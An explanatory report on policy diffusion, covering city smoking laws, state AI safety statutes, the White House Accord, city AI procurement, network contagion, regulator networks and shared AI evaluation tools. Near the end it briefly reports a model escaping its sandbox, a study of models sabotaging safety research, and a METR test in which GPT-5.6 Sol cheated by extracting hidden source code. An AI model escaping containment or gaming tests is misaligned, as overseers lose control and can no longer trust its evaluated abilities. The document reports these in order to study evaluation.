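Early adopters can also make a broader law less likely. If the people who most want smoking limits live in a few cities and those cities pass them, campaigners may see no need to lobby the state. Shipan and Volden, in *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), call this the pressure valve effect. They call the opposite, in which each local law makes a state law more likely, the snowball effect.

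### What turns city laws into state laws

Shipan and Volden tested both ideas on the fifty states from 1975 to 2000, using the same event-history method they used for cities. They tracked state limits on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and sales of loose cigarettes, which are easier for young people to get than full packs. For each kind of law, they calculated the share of a state's population living in cities that already had a similar law.

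On average, that share made no significant difference to whether the state acted. The two effects could have been canceling each other out, so the researchers let the effect vary with how professional the legislature was, using a score that reflects pay, staff and the length of sessions. In that model, ten more percentage points of covered population multiply the odds of a state law by

$$\exp\big[0.1\times(-4.54+14.03\,P)\big]$$

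where $P$ is the legislature's score. In a state that scores 0.1, the odds fall by 27%. In Michigan, which scored about 0.5, they rise by 28%. The two effects balance at 0.32, but Shipan and Volden could be 90% confident of a pressure valve only below 0.20 and of a snowball only above 0.52. The pressure valve was the stronger effect in just over half of the states.

Legislators' pay gives much the same result as the score. For restaurant laws, the model estimates these chances that a state will act in a given year:

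| Legislators' yearly pay | No city has a law | Local laws cover half the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | near zero |
| $35,000 | about 2.5% | about 2.5% |
| $70,000 | under 2% | over 16% |

Well-paid legislators usually have the staff and time to find out how a local law worked, and those who hope for statewide office need policies to campaign on. They may also listen more to restaurant owners who want restaurants in the next town to face the same limits. In New York, state policymakers were reassured because the restaurant industry had not collapsed under local limits. Legislators with little time may decide that the cities have already dealt with the problem.

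Strong advocates matter too, though the evidence is weaker. When health groups were not among a state's 20 most influential lobbies, each extra percentage point of covered population lowered the odds of a state law by more than 3%. When they were in the top ten, each extra point raised the odds by just over 2%. But when the researchers analyzed the three kinds of law separately, the difference was significant only for laws on loose cigarettes.

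The model also leaves out state population. States with well-paid legislators tend to be large, so some of the apparent effect of legislative professionalism could be due to population.

Federal pressure had a clearer effect. In 1992, Congress threatened to withhold drug and alcohol treatment grants from states that failed to stop illegal cigarette sales to minors. The odds that a state would restrict loose cigarettes then tripled. The model counts every year from 1993 on as after the threat, so its estimate would include the effects of anything else that changed around then. But the odds of limiting smoking in restaurants and government buildings, which the threat did not cover, showed no such rise, so a coincidence is less likely.

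### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Frontier safety frameworks have also spread through state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul said the New York law builds on California's. An Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

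New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. The state's attorney general has created a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

California and New York have some of the best-paid legislators in the country, so Shipan and Volden's results suggest we should expect a snowball effect there. But we can't confirm the theory from two states that acted without comparing them with states that didn't. Companies' frameworks also aren't much like city laws, since no voters or council approved them.

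Some companies have their own reasons to want a law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that without it, competition could tempt companies to disclose less. Restaurant owners who want the next town to have the same smoking limits have a similar reason.

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Those that make the most capable models and sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework and sharing it with the EU's AI Office. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but the act's duties still apply to it, and the EU gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Rivals can read and copy a framework published under California's law, but not one that only a regulator sees.

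The fines in these laws are small for the companies concerned. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the larger fine is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. In the invented game between two AI companies, a $3 million fine that was sure to be imposed for skipping the safety test would only cancel what a company gains by skipping it while its rival tests. It would not persuade either company to be the first to test. The laws may have more effect by making broken promises public, which could drive away customers and recruits.

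### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far chosen pledges over a law of this kind. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The one-page document calls for four layers of checks, some by outside evaluators and some by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, which also publish frontier safety frameworks, did not sign.

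On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI had already paused training after a model escaped its sandbox, which showed why a company might want such controls.

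The accord calls for practices, such as audits, that competition between the companies had done little to spread. A shared deadline helps companies that would hire an auditor if their rivals did. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

The accord could either increase or relieve pressure for a law. It mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu reports that Sacks treated the matter as settled. If members of Congress agree with Sacks, the accord will have made a law less likely. If the auditors find serious problems and publish them, advocates for a law will have evidence to cite.

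### What official rules ask of deployers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover companies that build the most capable models, not the hospitals and schools that buy AI systems. Europe's AI Act does cover buyers. It sets duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets into a school. These deployers have to:

- follow the supplier's instructions
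- give the job of overseeing the system to people with the training and authority to do it
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell employees, and the people whom its decisions affect, that they are using it

Public bodies also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

The act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Employers that had prepared early gained little from it, which is a reason to wait when the next deadline approaches.

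American deployers have had more advice than law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a hospital's note-writing tool, governing would include deciding who is responsible for the tool, and mapping would mean finding out who uses its notes and whom an error could hurt. The staff would measure how often the tool makes errors and manage the risk by fixing it, limiting its use or dropping it. The framework lets the hospital decide what error rate is acceptable.

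Legislators can give a voluntary standard legal weight by citing it in a law. Colorado's 2024 AI law required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management program and named NIST's framework as a standard for judging it. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's effective date.

### How AI gets past a city's buyers

A large buyer can impose a practice without any law by refusing to buy from vendors that don't follow it. Cities have reason to try, because most of them buy their AI. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read whatever city AI policies, purchasing handbooks and contract templates they could get. Five of the seven cities could not develop their own AI.

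In a full purchase, the city publishes a request for proposals, a committee scores the vendors' answers, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. The city can ask about safety at each step. Cities have added questions from the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, which covers a system's training data and test performance. The coalition's contract terms also require vendors to have a plan for responding to incidents. Most of the cities used only the items that mattered most to them.

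Much AI never goes through a full purchase:

| How the tool arrives | What the city may skip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's purchasing card | Bidding, negotiation and often any review | A chatbot subscription |
| Free online service | The same | A transcription tool |
| Donation | Bidding | Predictive policing software that Palantir gave New Orleans |
| Another government's contract | Bidding and new safety terms | A town joins a larger city's deal |
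| New feature in existing software | The purchase itself | An AI notetaker in Zoom |

Cities let employees make small purchases without approval because they assume that cheap things carry little risk, but a cheap AI tool can expose residents' data. In a hypothetical city that requires approval only for purchases above $10,000, thirty employees could buy chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month, for a total of $7,200 a year, and paste thousands of residents' records into them. At one real city, an employee used a free transcription tool that had no proper way of getting consent to collect data, and an IT leader worried about what it might reveal about residents.

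Older rules largely determine whether anyone notices when a city acquires an AI tool. One city sends anything that involves a vendor through central review, even a donation. In another, the IT department often learns about small purchases only after they are made. Cities that already had privacy offices tended to ask vendors about training data and consent, while staff in cities without privacy or surveillance rules spoke more favorably of AI policing tools.

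Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI through these side routes, but they base this on interviews and did not count purchases. They found the cities through their own contacts, and their sample leans toward large ones. A typical small city probably checks less than these seven do.

Asking vendors questions did not always help either. They often refused to answer, calling the information proprietary. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it might give false information. A privacy manager said that when vendors did report a performance figure, her department couldn't tell whether it was good.

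The most important factor was whether the person reviewing the tool could stop the purchase. An IT director whose city requires AI reviews turned down a vendor that would not share basic performance data. In other cities, reviewers lacked that power, and purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards. Vendors would have far more reason to share such data if dozens of agencies refused to buy without it, but the cities interviewed had mostly negotiated separately.

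### Rules that come too early

California required safety frameworks 28 months after Anthropic published the first one. That is far too short a time to find out whether they prevent serious harm, so legislators were writing a common but unproven practice into law.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can still shape it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, changing it is expensive. They warn that prescriptive rules for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law. Bengio and colleagues also see a risk of entrenching measures that don't work, but warn that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

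SB 53 partly avoids locking in outdated tests because each company writes its own framework and can replace a test it finds useless without asking the legislature. However, a vague framework may satisfy the law. A law that named particular tests would be harder to evade, but companies might still be running those tests years after models had learned to recognize them.

Legal definitions can also become outdated. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and better training methods could let a company build an equally capable model with fewer. The law requires a state agency to review its definitions every year, which takes little effort and could keep them current if legislators act on the agency's advice.

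Companies may also help write the rules that cover them. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation often serves the regulated firms because each has far more at stake than any single voter. SB 53 is a weak example of this. Large AI companies already had frameworks, so the duty to publish one added little work for them, and the revenue threshold exempts smaller rivals. A rule that required expensive outside tests of every developer would fit Stigler's argument better.

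### When a higher government blocks local trials

Shipan and Volden found that state laws barring cities from passing their own smoking rules nearly eliminated new local smoking laws. For AI, the dispute is mostly over whether the federal government will block state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither the failed moratorium nor the order kept California's SB 53 from taking effect or New York from registering developers.

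If federal law preempted state AI rules, researchers would lose the most evidence about rules for deployers. A large AI company publishes one framework for the whole country, so once California requires it, people in Texas can read it too, and comparing the two states reveals little. A school or hospital follows its own state's rules, so if one state requires audits of AI-written notes and its neighbor doesn't, researchers can compare their error rates. Local governments can try rules such as New York City's audit law for hiring software only if their state allows it.

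Like preemption, a national audit requirement would end the comparison between audited and unaudited hospitals, in this case because every hospital would be audited. Legislators could preserve some of the comparison by starting the requirement a year earlier in half of the states, though hospitals in those states would probably complain.

### Deployers too small to comply

A rule that a big city can follow easily may overwhelm a small town. Suppose reviewing an AI tool takes 40 hours of staff time, and a city and a town each use 30 tools. The reviews take 1,200 hours in each place, which is 0.3% of the annual working hours of a city IT department with 200 people and 30% for a town department with two. The town is likely to skip the reviews, or to fill in the forms without reviewing the tools.

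Among the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed, those in smaller cities were less likely to know about templates and peer networks, and they felt overwhelmed by the hype around new tools. Some interviewees wanted an outside body to certify AI systems so that each city would not have to judge them alone. Certification would move most of the 40 hours to an organization with the right expertise. However, it would not show whether a tool suits a particular town's residents, and a careless certifier's mistakes would reach every buyer.

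Contracts that several governments share might spread safety practices sooner. A town that joins a large city's contract usually accepts the terms as they are, so if the city secured the right to audit the tool and a plan for handling incidents, every town that joins later could get the same protections at almost no extra cost. Towns probably won't get protections that the city left out.

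## City networks, regulator networks and the pattern of ties

A town can join a large city's AI contract only if someone there knows the contract exists, which usually means knowing someone who works for another government. Network researchers call such contacts ties. They study the pattern of ties as well as their number, because the same practice can spread quickly through one network and die out in another with just as many ties.

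### One contact or several

In a 1973 article, the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends for hearing about jobs. Close friends tend to know one another and hear the same news, while an acquaintance in another town may know of an opening that none of the friends has heard about. Granovetter thought the argument applied to "whatever is to be diffused".

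*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) limited the claim to simple contagions, such as a cold or a soccer score, which spread after a single contact. A complex contagion, such as joining a risky protest or buying unproven equipment, spreads only to people who see two or more others doing it.

Whether a complex contagion spreads to someone depends on how many different people expose them to it, not on how many meetings they have. Repeated meetings with one sick colleague do raise the chance of catching a cold. If each meeting passes it on with probability $P$, the chance of catching it after $E$ meetings is $1-(1-P)^E$. At 10% a meeting, the chance after ten meetings is 65%. But a hospital director who hears ten times from one friend that the friend's hospital publishes its AI errors still knows of only one hospital that does.

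Centola gives four reasons why people may need to hear of a practice from several sources before adopting it. A practice can become more useful or have fewer drawbacks once others have taken it up. It can also be more believable when several people vouch for it, and more respectable when it is no longer odd. Finally, excitement in a crowd can spread from person to person. The first three reasons could easily apply to AI safety practices. The first hospital in a city to publish its AI errors would get far more bad press than the fifth. An official who switches off a popular tool may look timid unless officials elsewhere have done the same. By contrast, a set of definitions can spread from a single source, as when Wyoming copied Washington's.

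### Twelve organizations on a clock

In a hypothetical network, twelve organizations are placed like the hours on a clock, each tied to the two nearest on each side. The organizations at 12 and 1 adopt a practice. If an organization needs only one adopting contact to follow, all twelve have the practice after three rounds. If it needs two, the organizations at 11 and 2 adopt next, because each is tied to both 12 and 1. Those at 10 and 3 follow, and the practice takes five rounds to reach everyone.

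If each organization is instead tied to those one and three places away, the network has the same number of ties but no triangles, meaning that no two tied organizations share a contact. A practice that needs one contact now spreads through the network in two rounds, faster than before. A practice that needs two never spreads beyond the first pair, 12 and 1, because no other organization is tied to both.

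| Ties | First adopters | Rounds if one contact is enough | Rounds if two are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and two places away | 12 and 1 | 3 | 5 |
| One and two places away | 12 and 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One and three places away | 12 and 1 | 2 | never spreads |
| One and three places away | 12 and 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last row shows that the spread depends heavily on which organizations adopt first. In the network without triangles, the organizations at 12 and 2 have no tie to each other but share three contacts, so the practice reaches everyone in four rounds. Someone trying to spread a demanding practice should therefore look for first adopters with contacts in common, who may not be the two organizations that already work most closely together.

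In larger networks, a complex contagion needs a wide bridge, Centola's term for several ties between two groups instead of one. According to *Complex contagions* (2022), innovations from farm equipment to Twitter memberships have often spread from place to place because people who live near one another tend to have many ties in common. But wide bridges can also cover long distances, for example among groups of friends on Facebook.

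In the clock example, an organization with one adopting contact never adopts. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) drops that assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that ties to distant parts of a network speed up even complex contagions if people sometimes adopt after a single contact. Suppose each organization with one adopting contact has a 5% chance of adopting in each round. In the network without triangles, the pair at 12 and 1 has six such contacts, so there is a 26% chance in each round that at least one of them adopts, and any one of the six is enough for the practice to spread around the whole clock.

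Which account fits AI safety practices depends on how often organizations adopt a practice after seeing a single example, and nobody appears to have measured that. The frequency probably varies a lot. A city may copy a disclosure rule after one phone call but refuse a vendor only after several other cities have done so.

### Shared directors and local peers

The best-known comparison of how two practices spread through real networks comes from American companies that feared hostile takeovers in the 1980s. *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) tracked poison pills, which make a takeover prohibitively expensive for the buyer, and golden parachutes, which promise executives large payments if they lose their jobs in a takeover. Poison pills spread fast, through directors who sat on more than one company's board, while golden parachutes spread slowly,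 and companies tended to follow others in the same metropolitan area.

Directors' ties reach across the country, so a practice that one respected director can explain to a board may travel quickly. Because golden parachutes made executives rich, their spread may have depended more on whether other business people in town found them acceptable. But the two practices differed in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show that one needed more contacts to spread than the other.

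Chu and Davis (2016) found that shared directors no longer explained how practices spread among large American companies. Researchers studying AI companies or hospitals would therefore have to find out which ties carry practices now, rather than assume they are the same ones as forty years ago.

### Climate networks and the cities already ahead

Cities have been building networks to share climate policies since the early 1990s, so there is more research on them than on AI networks. The findings on how far the benefits reach are not very encouraging. *Cities, Europeanization and Multi-level Governance* (Kern and Bulkeley, 2009) describes European climate networks as networks of pioneers for pioneers, in which a core of active cities got most of the benefit and many other members did little beyond joining.

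Later research points the same way:

- *Cities to the rescue?* (2017) examined 13 climate networks and found that most members were in Europe and North America and that only a minority of the networks had committed to quantified emission goals.
- In the Kitakyushu Initiative, an environmental network that ran from 2000 to 2010, the cities that taught others tended to be in richer countries or to have a stronger environmental commitment, according to *Explaining policy teaching versus learning in environmental transnational municipal networks*.
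- In the C40, a climate network of very large cities, the cities that looked for information and the cities that others asked were different groups.

In the C40, cities also sought information more often from cities that shared their language or region. Cities with better climate performance exchanged more information, as did cities whose governing body included people from outside city hall. These findings describe who asks whom for information, and a city can ask many others without changing its own practices.

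Joining a network may not even lead city officials to seek policies from other cities. In *The Rules of Engagement*, Enseñado, Edelenbos and van den Dool considered 14 possible reasons why some city officials actively share and seek climate policies. According to IHS's *How do cities learn to fight climate change?*, three of them mattered: how often the officials worked on climate, how much pressure the local climate put on their city, and how long they had worked in city government. Formal membership in a network did not by itself predict engagement. People who regularly built contacts in other cities did much to keep exchanges going.

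Domorenok and Zito (2021) found some learning among local governments in the Covenant of Mayors, a European climate initiative, but only where they had political leadership, motivated and knowledgeable staff, and regional coordination. Kern (2019), in *Cities as leaders in EU multilevel climate governance*, argues that closing the gap between leading and lagging cities requires links between cities and higher levels of government as well as among cities.

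If AI networks work the same way, a city with a privacy office and a curious IT director will benefit a lot from joining one, while a town with neither will get little more than access to shared documents. This is an inference from climate policy. Small towns may do somewhat better with AI networks, because AI templates are easier to use than climate plans, which often need new buses or buildings.

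### What regulator networks change

Regulators of banks and stock markets have networks too, mostly because governments could not agree on global rules. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* describes how national regulators, without treaties or a global authority, set up informal groups to exchange ideas, coordinate enforcement and negotiate common standards. One is the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate stock markets.

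Slaughter (2004) argues that regulator networks make national rules more alike even when they only share information. A body that can offer a survey of many countries and a considered code of best practices gains authority as it covers more countries. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala adds that similar rules can make formal agreements easier to reach later.

There are two main explanations of how the rules spread. Regulators may adopt a standard because the colleagues they meet have done so, which could be learning or emulation. Or regulators of large markets may use the network to press weaker regulators to adopt their rules, which is closer to coercion.

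Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, studied insider-trading rules in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. They found that countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt such rules. Countries that belonged to a wider forum, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), were more likely to enforce the rules they had adopted.

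A network can also stop mattering after some years. Van der Heijden and Schalk (2020), in *Network relationships and standard adoption*, studied an IOSCO agreement under which regulators promise to help one another with investigations, even if this means changing secrecy laws at home. They followed 104 regulators from 2002 to 2015 and counted two regulators as tied if they had signed an agreement with each other.

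From 2002 to 2007, regulators whose partners had all signed the IOSCO agreement signed at about eight times the rate of regulators whose partners had not. From 2007 to 2011, which included the financial crisis, they signed at 28 times the rate. These estimates are rough, and for the second period anything from about twice the rate to several hundred times would fit the data. After 2011, partners' decisions no longer made a detectable difference. By then 73% of the regulators had signed, and IOSCO had threatened to make signing a condition of membership, so pressure from IOSCO may have replaced pressure from partners.

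To allow for homophily, van der Heijden and Schalk estimated regulators' choice of partners together with their decision to sign. Regulators were less likely to make a separate agreement with a regulator that had already signed, probably because they no longer needed one. So signatories seeking each other out did not produce the pattern, which makes influence the more plausible explanation. The regulators could still have shared something that the data don't record, such as an adviser.

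In the first two periods, regulators were no more likely to sign if the partners who had already signed were well connected, which counts against the explanation based on power. But van der Heijden and Schalk measured power by a regulator's number of ties, and a regulator can have many ties without running a market that everyone wants access to. This may be why Bach and Newman reached a different result. The IOSCO agreement was also an easy case because it required less of regulators than many standards do and, as Raustiala's work suggests, became more useful to each signatory as others signed.

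### Faster, but not much further

In *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks and the domestic adoption of standards*, Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) asked whether regulators at the center of a network adopt its standards sooner. They studied the 29 members of the Committee of European Securities Regulators, which began work in 2001 and wrote voluntary standards. They measured how central a regulator was by adding up the years it had served with each other member on the network's board, committees and working groups.

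By 2006, regulators central to the network had adopted more of a 2003 standard on supervising companies' financial reports than others had. Most of the others then caught up. Maggetti and Gilardi's estimates imply that if one country had fully adopted the standard in 2006 and another had adopted none of it, about two-thirds of the gap between them would close by 2010. Some of this narrowing is automatic, because a country that has adopted the whole standard can't adopt any more of it.

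The effect on timing could mean that central regulators heard more and got more help, or that they had written the standard to suit themselves, since a working group of the members drafted it. Maggetti and Gilardi lean toward the first explanation because being central seemed to affect the timing of adoption more than its eventual extent. They warn that other networks probably achieve less, because this was the most developed network of its kind and the standard was its most widely adopted.

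A delay of four years would matter more for AI than for financial reports, because models change so much faster than accounting rules.

### The effect of joining and the kind of organization that joins

Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, found that countries were much more likely to join the securities or insurance network if they had an independent regulator and if the industry made up a large share of their economy. The central regulators in the European committee also came mostly from older EU members and, among newer members, from countries with large financial industries. Such countries might have adopted the standards early even without a network.

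An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Of 1,000 public agencies, 300 have privacy staff. Half of those 300 have a plan for AI incidents, compared with a tenth of the other 700. Joining a network has no effect on whether an agency has a plan. But agencies with privacy staff are keener to join:

| | Members | Members with a plan | Non-members | Non-members with a plan |
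|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy staff | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| No privacy staff | 100 | 10 | 600 | 60 |
| All agencies | 300 | 110 (37%) | 700 | 110 (16%) |

Network members are more than twice as likely to have a plan, even though the network had no effect. Comparing agencies that have privacy staff only with each other would remove the difference, but researchers can't do the same for a factor like an IT director's enthusiasm, which rarely appears in the data.

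If dates show that agencies usually write their plans before they join a network, the network can't be the reason for the plans. A better method would be for a network to offer its members personal help in random order, then compare those who got it early with those still waiting. This would measure the effect of the help, though not of joining, and it would cost almost nothing, since a network with a small staff can't help everyone at once.

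### The GovAI Coalition

The GovAI Coalition is the largest known network for AI practices among American public agencies. By its own account, it began when San José asked AI vendors for more information about privacy and their use of data, and the vendors were reluctant to give it. City staff found that other agencies had the same complaint, and about 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023.

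A single city has little power over a vendor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering a city's questions properly would cost a vendor a one-time $20,000 in staff time, and that each contract brings in $5,000 of profit. The vendor would rather lose the business of one city, or even three, than answer. If five cities insist on the same answers, the vendor stands to lose $25,000, so answering is cheaper. Requiring answers is therefore of little use to a city that does it alone, which is Centola's first reason why a practice may need several adopters. Standard questions also lower the vendor's cost, because it can answer once for every city.

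In March 2024 the GovAI Coalition published an open letter, templates for an AI policy, and the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe their systems. By August 2025, according to its slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025), it also offered a governance handbook, a standard vendor agreement, a plan for responding to AI incidents and a form for assessing an algorithm's impact. In the slides, the coalition advises agencies to decide early which uses of AI to prohibit, and to upload their finished policies so that other members can learn from them.

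At that point the coalition had over 850 agencies and 2,500 individual members. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that in 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies in several countries, including Canada, Britain and Spain. The number of agencies grew seventeenfold in the first 21 months and has grown much more slowly since. Even if every member agency belonged to a different American city or county, the coalition would include only about 4% of the roughly 22,000 that exist.

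Many more agencies join than contribute. The slides report more than 50 vendor FactSheets and more than 50 shared examples of how governments use AI. If each example came from a different agency, about 6% of the agencies had shared one. The slides put the number of shared contracts at over 50 in one place and over 100 in another. They also report that members have written AI policies based on the templates, but don't give a number.

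There is little outside evidence that cities use the templates. The best so far comes from Johnson and colleagues, who found selective use of the FactSheet in the seven cities they studied, but their interviews ended only three months after the templates came out. *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (Liu, 2026) mentions the templates in an analysis of 24 local policies but doesn't measure how many drew on them. Researchers could measure this with fairly little effort by comparing the policies with the template, as Memon and colleagues did for state school guidance. Finding out whether anyone follows the incident plan would take visits or interviews.

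An official needs only one contact to download a template, and the coalition is well suited to that because every member can reach the same website. Using the FactSheet to turn down a vendor is harder, and an official may want to hear from several cities that have done it. The coalition's committees, open member discussions and yearly meeting can provide those contacts. Officials who can attend regularly will benefit most, and a town clerk who also runs payroll probably can't. The six cities on the board (San José, Bellevue, Long Beach, San Antonio, San Diego and St. Paul) all have more than 100,000 residents, which is similar to the pattern Kern and Bulkeley describe.

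In 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation. Macasero reports that getting federal nonprofit status should take about nine months. Board members would then serve as individuals, with no seats reserved for particular cities. The coalition would depend less on San José, which was facing a $56 million budget deficit at the time.

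The nonprofit also plans to raise money from paid events, training and corporate sponsors. Some sponsors may be companies that have to fill in the FactSheet. The coalition began because vendors would not answer questions, so a public rule against taking money from companies whose products its members are reviewing would protect its main purpose. Charging for training could also keep out the smallest agencies, which need it most.

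### What else city networks carry

Before the GovAI Coalition, Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York had founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights in 2018. It had 50 members by late 2023, according to *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* (Klaus and Polsky, 2023). Many cities were looking to it for guidance on AI, although its founders set it up for digital rights in general. Klaus and Polsky also cite an atlas of 165 AI initiatives in 63 cities, and few of those cities had an overall strategy. They wrote that cities and states had so far built few connections on AI policy with one another or with national governments.

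Older associations are now joining in. The U.S. Conference of Mayors' *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026) grew out of workshops in which mayors kept asking for real examples from other cities. It recommends the guidelines of Boston and Sugar Land, Texas, and suggests looking to the GovAI Coalition when drafting a policy. A mayor who hears of the coalition from a neighboring city, the playbook and a conference has three sources, but their information may all have come originally from San José.

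The playbook is a joint product with Google, which sells AI to governments, and it promotes AI as well as giving advice on safety. It tells mayors to set clear rules on data and make a person responsible for checking what AI produces. It also quotes the head of the conference urging them "to just start" and not wait for the perfect moment. Ties between cities can spread a new tool as easily as the rules for using it, and vendors' sales staff also promote the tool.

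### The network of government AI institutes

National governments have a much smaller network for testing AI models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments announced that they intended to build it, and it first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

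The member institutes test models together. The first exercise, a 2024 pilot, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later ones compared how models behave in different languages and tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Testing the same model lets the institutes see whether their results agree and, if not, why.

If all ten members work with one another, they have 45 ties, and any two of them share eight contacts. Even a demanding practice should spread easily in a group like that, but it will have more trouble spreading beyond it. Most countries are not members, and a government outside the network with a contact at one institute has only a narrow bridge to it, which spreads news better than practices.

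The dates give mixed evidence on whether the network encouraged governments to set up institutes. Britain, the United States and Japan had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the network can't be the reason. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024, the month of the first meeting, and may have wanted one in time for it. Australia joined as a founding member but announced its institute only a year later. The network may have influenced that decision, or the government may have already planned an institute and been slow to fund it.

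## How evaluation methods move between organizations

Government institutes that test AI models together can compare results only if they run the same test in the same way. This is harder than sharing a policy, because several people or teams handle a test before it affects a decision, and details can get lost each time.

| Stage | What often goes missing |
|---|---|
| Someone builds a test | The reasons for including some tasks and leaving out others |
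| The builder publishes it | Tasks that the builder keeps secret |
| Another organization runs it | Full access to the model, and practice in getting the most out of it |
| That organization adapts it | Comparability with the original scores |
| Someone acts on the result | The score at which a decision should change |

### Tests as shared software

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, a free program for building and running tests of AI models. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that puts each task to the model, and a scorer that marks the answers. A school district could use it to test whether a homework chatbot reveals other students' records. The dataset might be 200 requests for records, and the scorer would search the replies for the names of fictional students planted in the database. Another district could download the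 test, change the names and have a result the same day.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one AI model questions another and tries to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic built it on Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. Before the release, UK AISI used an early version of Petri to build tests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, replaced its in-house software with Inspect for the 2026 version of its main test.

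Evaluation software doesn't include the judgment of the people who built it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. To reach that result, someone had to decide whether bad code was sabotage or an ordinary mistake, and another team using the same software might decide differently.

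People who build tests also have good reasons to publish only part of them. Once the questions are online, companies may train new models on them, even by accident, and high scores are then weak evidence of ability. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so others can read how it measures models but can't fully repeat its measurements. A list of questions about making pathogens would be dangerous to publish even if no model trained on it.

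Outside checks seem to be rare in alignment research, the study of whether AI systems reliably do what people intend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reviewed ten papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (in which outsiders attack a system to find weaknesses) of its main claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share could be as high as 28%, but even that would be low for a field whose claims companies rely on when they release products.

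### One test, three scores

METR's main test measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

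| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the test can measure |

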